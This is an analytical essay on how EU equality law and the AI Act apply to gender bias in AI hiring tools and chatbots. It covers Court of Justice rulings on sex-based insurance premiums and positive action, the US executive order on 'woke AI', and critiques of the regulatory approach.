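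Two directives of 2024 strengthened the national equality bodies, which help victims of discrimination. Directive (EU) 2024/1500 covers equality between women and men at work, and Directive (EU) 2024/1499 covers most other grounds and areas. Member States had until 19 June 2026 to put them into national law. Equality bodies must be independent, have enough resources, and be able to investigate suspected discrimination, give an opinion or decision, and take part in court proceedings. The preambles mention the risks of automated systems, including AI, and the need for suitable technical staff and equipment, though a small body may find it hard to recruit people who can audit a language model.

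Article 77 of the AI Act also lets equality bodies obtain any documents that companies or authorities keep under the Act, if they need them for their work. Since the Omnibus, they have had to request the documents through the market surveillance authority, which must act "without undue delay" and obtain them from the company if necessary. If the documents do not settle the matter, an equality body can ask the authority to arrange a technical test of the system, which could include a name-swap audit.

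### A rejected applicant's claim

Suppose that in 2028 a woman who took three years off to look after her children applies for a technician job at a private company. The company's new hiring tool ranks the 400 applicants, and she receives a rejection by email. She suspects that the tool marks people down for career breaks.

An applicant first has to know that the company used AI. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the company must tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. This duty applies from December 2027. Until then, applicants depend on the GDPR's more limited rules about automated decisions.

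A woman rejected by a company that used AI to assess her job application can ask why. Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A job rejection probably qualifies.

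It is unclear when this right starts. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it, so it formally applied from 2 August 2026. But the postponed part includes the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk, and nobody can use the right, until December 2027.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an analysis arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains a similar right. The GDPR right is stronger in some ways. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn how the check had used her data, and suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data.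 For the technician, a comparable answer would show what her rank would have been without the career break. But the GDPR right covers only automated decisions, including scores on which the final decision strongly depends.

Suppose the explanation confirms that the career break lowered her score. This isn't yet evidence of sex discrimination, because the tool may treat men with career breaks the same way. She needs to show that the rule puts women at a particular disadvantage, and for that she needs figures for the other applicants:

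| | Applied | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 240 | 48 | 20% |
| Women | 160 | 16 | 10% |

A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so a court might well presume indirect discrimination. But only the company has these figures, and neither Article 86 nor *Meister* entitles her to see them. As a private employer, the company did not have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment. The provider should have examined its data for bias, but its documentation goes to the authorities, not to applicants.

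Her best option is probably to ask the equality body to investigate. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority that someone has broken the AI Act, a right that Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes. A complaint is cheap and could lead to a fine or a corrected product, but it would not get her compensation.

A woman whose application is rejected may run out of time to bring a claim before she has the evidence. National law sets the deadline, and Germany's equality act of 2006 set it at two months after the rejection. An equality body that has to request documents through another authority could easily take longer to get them.

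If she gets the figures and a court presumes discrimination, the company has to justify its rule. It could argue that technicians need up-to-date skills, but it would then have to show that penalising every career break is an appropriate and necessary way to find people who have them. That may be difficult if a short practical test would identify them better. Not knowing how the vendor's tool works is not a defence in itself.

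She may not win much even then. The directive requires real and effective compensation, but it lets Member States cap the amount if the employer proves that she would not have got the job anyway. With 400 applicants for one job, that will usually be true.

A man could bring the same claim, and might have better evidence if the tool resembled the many language models that favour women in name-swap audits. If swapping only his name changed the result, that would point to direct discrimination, which the company could not defend as a reasonable way to choose staff. He would still need someone with access to the tool to run the test.

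### Standards and the Council of Europe's convention

Technical standards are supposed to turn the AI Act's general duties into specific instructions. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the Commission's request. If a provider follows an official standard, the authorities presume it has met the requirements the standard covers, which is known as a "presumption of conformity".

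The Omnibus stated in July 2026 that the standards were late. Until they are complete, providers have to decide for themselves what counts as an adequate examination for bias. Even the completed standards may leave much of that decision to providers. A standard could set a maximum gap between women's and men's selection rates, or only require providers to choose a measure and record the results. The second option would be easier to agree on because the measures conflict, but it would not provide the "specified criteria" for audits that Parliament requested in 2021.

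The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the Union, has its own AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty requires its parties to ensure that AI activities respect equality, "including gender equality". The Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By mid-2025, too few had done so.

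The convention would probably change little inside the Union, which intends to carry it out mainly through the AI Act. The convention's duties apply to governments and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party can either apply its rules to other companies or take other suitable measures. A job applicant could not use the convention to sue an employer. It may matter more in countries without a law like the AI Act.

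### Can product-safety law protect rights?

The AI Act uses the same approach as the Union's laws on toys and machinery. The manufacturer checks the product against general requirements, preferably by following a standard, and the authorities inspect the market. Yusifli, a researcher in labour law, argues that this framework, with its many preconditions, does not adequately address the unequal power of employers and workers, and wants additional laws specifically about AI at work.

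This criticism has considerable merit. A hiring model's effect on women depends partly on each employer's cutoff, so the provider can't fully test for it in advance, whereas a toymaker can test for lead before selling a toy. The provider also has an obvious interest in passing its own assessment. Which measure of fairness to use is partly a political question, and engineers on a standards committee are not especially qualified to answer it.

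The Act's defenders can reply that it was never meant to replace equality law. Meeting a standard creates a presumption that a tool complies with the AI Act, not that an employer has complied with Directive 2006/54/EC. An equality lawsuit depends on a victim who knows what happened, but the Act requires providers to look for bias even if nobody complains. Providers must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of Union laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 2(11) lets Member States keep or adopt laws that protect workers better, so the Act does not prevent the additional rules that Yusifli wants.

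This reply is a fairly convincing account of how the two kinds of law could work together, but it depends on evidence gathered under one being available under the other, and the rules are weakest on this point. Authorities that can see the bias tests don't award compensation, and the people who can sue usually have no access to the tests. A modest remedy would be to require employers to give rejected applicants the selection rates for women and men whenever a high-risk system helped to make the decision. Employers could calculate these rates from their own records at little cost. For applicants like the technician, the two rates would probably be more useful than a longer explanation of the algorithm.

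## Should AI be required to reflect particular values?

The European Parliament's resolutions make two demands that are easy to confuse. One is that AI must not violate people's rights, for instance by rejecting a woman's job application because of her sex. The other is that AI must express certain values, which seems to be what Parliament meant in 2021 by AI that would "defend" the values of the Union. The demand about rights withstands the usual objections fairly well. The demand about values is hard to justify as a rule for every AI system, though it makes more sense for software that a government buys for its own schools.

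An AI system can meet the demand to respect fundamental rights without meeting the demand to respect European values, and vice versa. A ranking tool that produces only scores expresses no opinion about women, but it can still discriminate against them. A chatbot that tells both women and men that mothers belong at home contradicts a value in the EU Treaties, but it probably doesn't deny anyone a right.

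In its resolution on education and culture, the European Parliament mixed the demand that AI respect rights with the demand that it express values. Parliament justified the word "defend" by pointing out that poor data lead to poor predictions and so to discrimination, but that is a reason to improve data and supports only the demand about rights. A recital in the same resolution gives a better argument for expressing values, because education and broadcasting shape people's beliefs and can counter stereotypes. Parliament also wanted AI to defend multilingualism and "the conditions necessary for intercultural dialogue", and it is hard to see how an engineer would test a chatbot for those.

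### If a difference is real, why not use it?

Suppose 10% of the men a company hires leave within two years, and 20% of the women. A model that predicts who will stay would be more accurate if it deducted points from every woman. It would be right about the averages, yet 80% of the women would have stayed.

European law generally does not let an employer defend this deduction by showing that the statistics are correct. Insurers had such a defence for a while. Directive 2004/113/EC required equal premiums for women and men but let Member States permit differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used this exception for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law.

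In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down the directive's exception to equal premiums with effect from 21 December 2012. The Council had argued that women and men are not in comparable situations because they present different risks. The Court answered that the directive's purpose was equal premiums, which presupposed that their situations were comparable. It held that an exception with no time limit worked against that purpose and was incompatible with Articles 21 and 23 of the Charter.

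This is a narrower ruling than people often assume. The Court relied on the contradiction within the directive and did not hold that statistics about sex can never justify a difference. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, gave a fuller answer to the accuracy objection. Kokott (2010), in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, accepted that insurers have to judge people partly by group, because nobody can predict one person's accidents or death. But she gave several reasons why sex should not define the group:

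- People have no influence over their sex and, unlike their age, it does not naturally change. The same is true of race, and a health insurer could not charge by skin colour even if the risk of skin cancer varied with it.
- Sex often stands in for other things. Life expectancy, for example, depends heavily on work, eating habits and social conditions.
- Insurers use sex because it is easy to record, and convenience does not justify discrimination.

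The point about stand-ins is incomplete, since a stand-in can still improve predictions when the insurer cannot observe the real causes. The point about choice is better, but nobody chooses poor eyesight either, and few people would object to a car insurer asking about it. In hiring, a stronger reason may be that the harm accumulates. If every employer makes the same deduction, the women who would have stayed lose points with all of them, whereas one recruiter's odd prejudice keeps them out of only one job.

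Ignoring sex can also disadvantage women. Suppose young men cause an average of €500 of car insurance claims a year and young women €250. An insurer with equal numbers of each has to charge everyone €375, so the women pay €125 more than their average claims. Insurers can still use other risk factors, so average premiums for men and women may differ, but they cannot set a price based on sex alone. The simplest way to correct the American criminal-justice tools that overstated women's risk of rearrest was to add each person's sex to the inputs, but Kokott's reasoning would also count against that.

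The law allows some uses of data about a person's sex. The preamble to the insurance directive states that differences in healthcare which result from physical differences between women and men are not discrimination, so a medical model can take sex into account. The judgment bars insurers from charging men more because they cause more serious traffic accidents, but it does not stop anyone from stating that fact, so a chatbot may report it.

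The accuracy objection can therefore mostly be answered for a duty to respect rights. It is more serious for a duty to express values, because a developer anxious to defend equality might train a model to deny real differences. Claude's false answer that military fitness requirements are the same for women and men is the kind of error such training could produce.

### Would a preference for women be lawful?

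The conflict between definitions of fairness shows that equal treatment and equal results can require different AI systems. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar conflict in *Kalanke v Bremen* (1995), *Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997) and *Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000). In each case, a man had lost a public-sector post to a woman under a rule meant to correct a gender imbalance.

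| Case | The rule | The Court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* | An equally qualified woman automatically comes first if women hold under half the posts at that level | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* | An equally qualified woman comes first, unless reasons specific to a man tilt the balance | Lawful, on conditions |
| *Abrahamsson* | A sufficiently qualified woman comes before a better qualified man, unless the gap is too great | Unlawful |

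In *Kalanke*, a man and a woman in Bremen's parks department both wanted to become section manager, and a conciliation board judged them equally qualified. The Court held that giving the woman automatic priority was sex discrimination. It also found that Bremen, by aiming at equal representation at every level, had replaced equality of opportunity with the result it is supposed to produce. The Los Angeles Times' *European Court Rejects Using Quotas to Hire and Promote Women* reported that women's rights advocates would fight to amend the treaty. Since May 1999, the Treaty has expressly allowed Member States to give specific advantages to the under-represented sex at work.

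In *Marschall*, a case about a teacher's promotion, the Court had already softened its position. It accepted that employers might pass over an equally qualified woman because they fear, for example, that she will interrupt her career. Equal qualifications therefore do not guarantee equal chances, and a preference for women can be lawful if the employer assesses each candidate objectively and a man's individual circumstances can override the preference.

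In *Abrahamsson*, the University of Göteborg gave a woman a professorship although an appeals board considered a male candidate clearly the better scientist. The Court found this disproportionate, even under the new Treaty provision. It would have allowed a preference between candidates of nearly equal merit, again with an objective assessment of each candidate's personal situation.

A language model with a hidden preference for women would fail almost all of these conditions. The Court is most tolerant of preferences when candidates are close in merit, as they were in Rozado's audit. But nobody had adopted the models' preference to correct an imbalance, and it was not limited to professions with few women. No one could show that a man's circumstances would override it. *Abrahamsson* also requires selection criteria to be transparent and open to review, which a hidden preference is not. An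 employer therefore probably could not rely on these cases to defend the preference.

An employer can help women more safely by not penalising candidates for part-time work, leave or training delays caused by caring for children. The Court repeated in *Abrahamsson* that selection procedures may do this. A developer could apply the principle to a hiring tool by removing everyone's career breaks from its inputs. That would probably help more women than men, but fathers who took leave would benefit too, and the tool would not need data on anyone's sex.

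The courts have mostly settled that the right to equality at work means equal treatment, with narrow exceptions that an employer must apply openly. Parliament's 2025 reference to equal "outcomes" may go further than those rulings allow.

The conflict is a bigger problem for the demand that AI respect values. In *Marschall*, the Spanish, Austrian, Finnish and Swedish governments defended priority for women as a way to promote equality of opportunity, while the French and British governments argued that such priority went beyond promoting equality of opportunity. A chatbot asked about quotas could therefore "defend gender equality" by arguing for either side.

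### Whose values?

Developers can't avoid values, because tuning a model on human preferences means preferring some answers to others. Without legal requirements, the developer decides which answers to prefer. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most Europeans would probably accept all five, but equality between women and men is not among them, and OpenAI can change the list at any time.

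The Charter has a different standing because it has the force of a treaty, and its rights come from the European Convention on Human Rights and the constitutional traditions common to the Member States. It also constrains people in power. In *Test-Achats*, the consumer organisation and two individuals won even though six governments, the Council and the Commission took the opposite view. A user who thinks a model has departed from the Model Spec has no comparable remedy.

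But Parliament's reading of gender equality is distinct from the Charter, and some Members reject it. The European Parliament's *Report on the Gender Equality Strategy 2025* (2025), the committee draft of the November resolution, includes a minority position by Members Mathilde Androuët, Margarita de la Pisa Carrión, Elisabeth Dieringer and Sebastian Kruis. They accused the draft of promoting "transgender ideology", disparaging family responsibilities and interfering in how households divide domestic work. They also regretted that it proposed nothing against surrogacy or against violence towards women in public spaces. Parliament's final text did condemn surrogacy.

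The four Members' dissent shows how difficult it would be to make AI express gender equality, although they did not mention AI. The committee asked the Commission to include trans women in all gender equality measures, while the minority thought this made it impossible to define a woman. Both sides say they are defending women, but they would want a chatbot to give different answers if a user asked who counts as a woman, or whether mothers should stay at home with small children. The dissent is not an argument against a woman's right to the same score as an equally qualified man.

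The two demands overlap in one respect. The Court of Justice already treats discrimination arising from gender reassignment as sex discrimination, so an employer cannot simply adopt the dissenters' view when it configures a hiring tool. Outside such cases, the Charter protects disagreement. Parliament listed freedom of expression and information among the rights that AI must respect, and a law that made private chatbots argue for an official opinion would be hard to reconcile with that freedom.

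### Neutrality as an alternative

The United States government has tried to require neutral AI. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its premise is that people will increasingly learn from AI, so any social agenda built into a model can distort what they learn. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most destructive of these agendas. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, which matches the complaints about Google's Gemini.

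The order covers only large language models that federal agencies buy, and it says that the government should hesitate to regulate private products. Agencies may buy only models that developers built according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking** means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledges uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality** means that a model does not manipulate answers in favour of dogmas "such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

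A vendor can satisfy the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's question. If a vendor breaks the contract and does not fix the problem, it has to pay for removing the model.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, turned this into purchasing rules. OMB's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the second principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of prompts on political topics, and for details of any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures,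 and the memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Putting the rules into contracts took longer. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard clause on AI. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of it, including the "unbiased AI principles". Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final version includes some changes industry groups requested and took effect on 19 October. The Pentagon issued its own guidance a few days later, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

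The American and European positions on rights are closer than their language suggests. The American order counts discrimination by race or sex as part of DEI, so the US government would object to a hiring model that penalizes men, and EU law would prohibit it. A name-swap audit would be a sensible test for either government.

The order conflicts with the European Parliament's position on values. It lists "unconscious bias" among the concepts that should not be built into models, while Parliament asked in January 2021 for developers to remove "conscious and unconscious" gender bias. The order is hardly neutral here. Psychologists have studied unconscious bias for decades, and a truth-seeking model should describe their evidence, including its weaknesses, whether or not an administration likes the concept.

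Complete neutrality is also impossible for some tasks. A model can give a woman and a man the same score and set out both sides of an argument about quotas, but no choice of gender is neutral when it writes a story about a nurse.

The order's most defensible feature is its limited scope. A government that buys software for its own staff can choose what that software is like, just as a school authority chooses textbooks. Similarly, a European education ministry could require a classroom tutor to show women as engineers, but it would need a much better reason to require this of every chatbot adults use at home.

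### Cost and innovation

Rules against bias cost money, and they can favour large companies. If compliance costs €100,000 regardless of firm size, a provider with 1,000 customers pays €100 per customer, while one with 10 customers pays €10,000. In paragraph 15 of its 2021 resolution, Parliament answered that efforts against bias should not halt progress. This sets almost no limit, since a rule could slow progress a great deal without halting it. In the same resolution, Parliament expected ethical AI to raise productivity and growth, but gave no evidence.

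Cost is a weak excuse for violating a right. In *Test-Achats*, Kokott rejected higher insurance costs as a justification for unequal premiums, although she noted that nobody had claimed equal premiums would seriously endanger insurers' finances. Cost is still a good reason to choose cheaper methods. A name-swap audit of 1,000 applications, with two versions of each and three runs per version, takes 6,000 model requests, which would probably cost less than having a lawyer review the provider's documentation.

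Requiring AI to express values makes costs harder to contain, because a developer can never show that a chatbot defends equality well enough. The American approach has a similar problem. Technology companies objected to the draft clause even though the executive order told officials to avoid being too prescriptive.

### Is the demand too weak?

Some critics think that European policy asks for too little. Olczak, in *Artificial intelligence, fundamental rights and intersectionality*, argues that the Union's laws on data protection, online platforms and AI neglect intersectional discrimination, which arises from a combination of characteristics such as sex and ethnicity. An audit that checks one characteristic at a time can miss this completely. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and a tool selects these numbers:

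| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 50 | 30 | 80 of 200 |
| Ethnic minority | 30 | 50 | 80 of 200 |
| Total | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

The tool selects 40% of women, 40% of men and 40% of each ethnic group, so it passes both checks. Yet it selects minority women much less often than majority women or minority men, and it selects majority men just as rarely. An audit by sex or ethnicity alone would miss both disparities. Real figures seldom cancel out this neatly, but partial cancellation is quite possible.

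This criticism strengthens the demand that AI respect fundamental rights, but most employers have too few applicants to compare every combination. Name-swap audits partly avoid this problem because researchers can create as many versions of an application as they need.

Henkemeier and Goodger (2026) argue in *The EU must mainstream gender in AI policy* that AI reflects the values and biases of the people who fund and develop it, and that the AI Act does not acknowledge the unequal power of women and men. They also point out that the code of practice for general-purpose models does not classify gender-based discrimination or violence as a systemic risk, which leaves each developer to judge whether it is one. They want gender-sensitive standards that include methods for auditing bias.

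Henkemeier and Goodger's point about funders is more convincing than the claim about programmers that Cowgill and colleagues tested. A program that makes fake nude pictures is harmful because someone decided to build and sell it, and the European Union has since banned such tools. Henkemeier and Goodger also suggest that more representative data could help reduce AI-enabled violence. That seems unlikely for this kind of program, since more varied photographs might only make it work on more women.

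Some critics rightly say that better software cannot fix a social problem by itself. According to the explanatory statement in the committee's 2025 report, unpaid care keeps about 7.7 million women in the Union out of the labour market, compared with 450,000 men. Most of these women will never be assessed by a hiring tool, so even a perfectly fair one would do little for them. Such tools still should not discriminate against the women who do apply. But the Treaties give the Union's institutions the task of promoting equality, and affordable care would help those 7.7 million women more than any opinion a chatbot could express.
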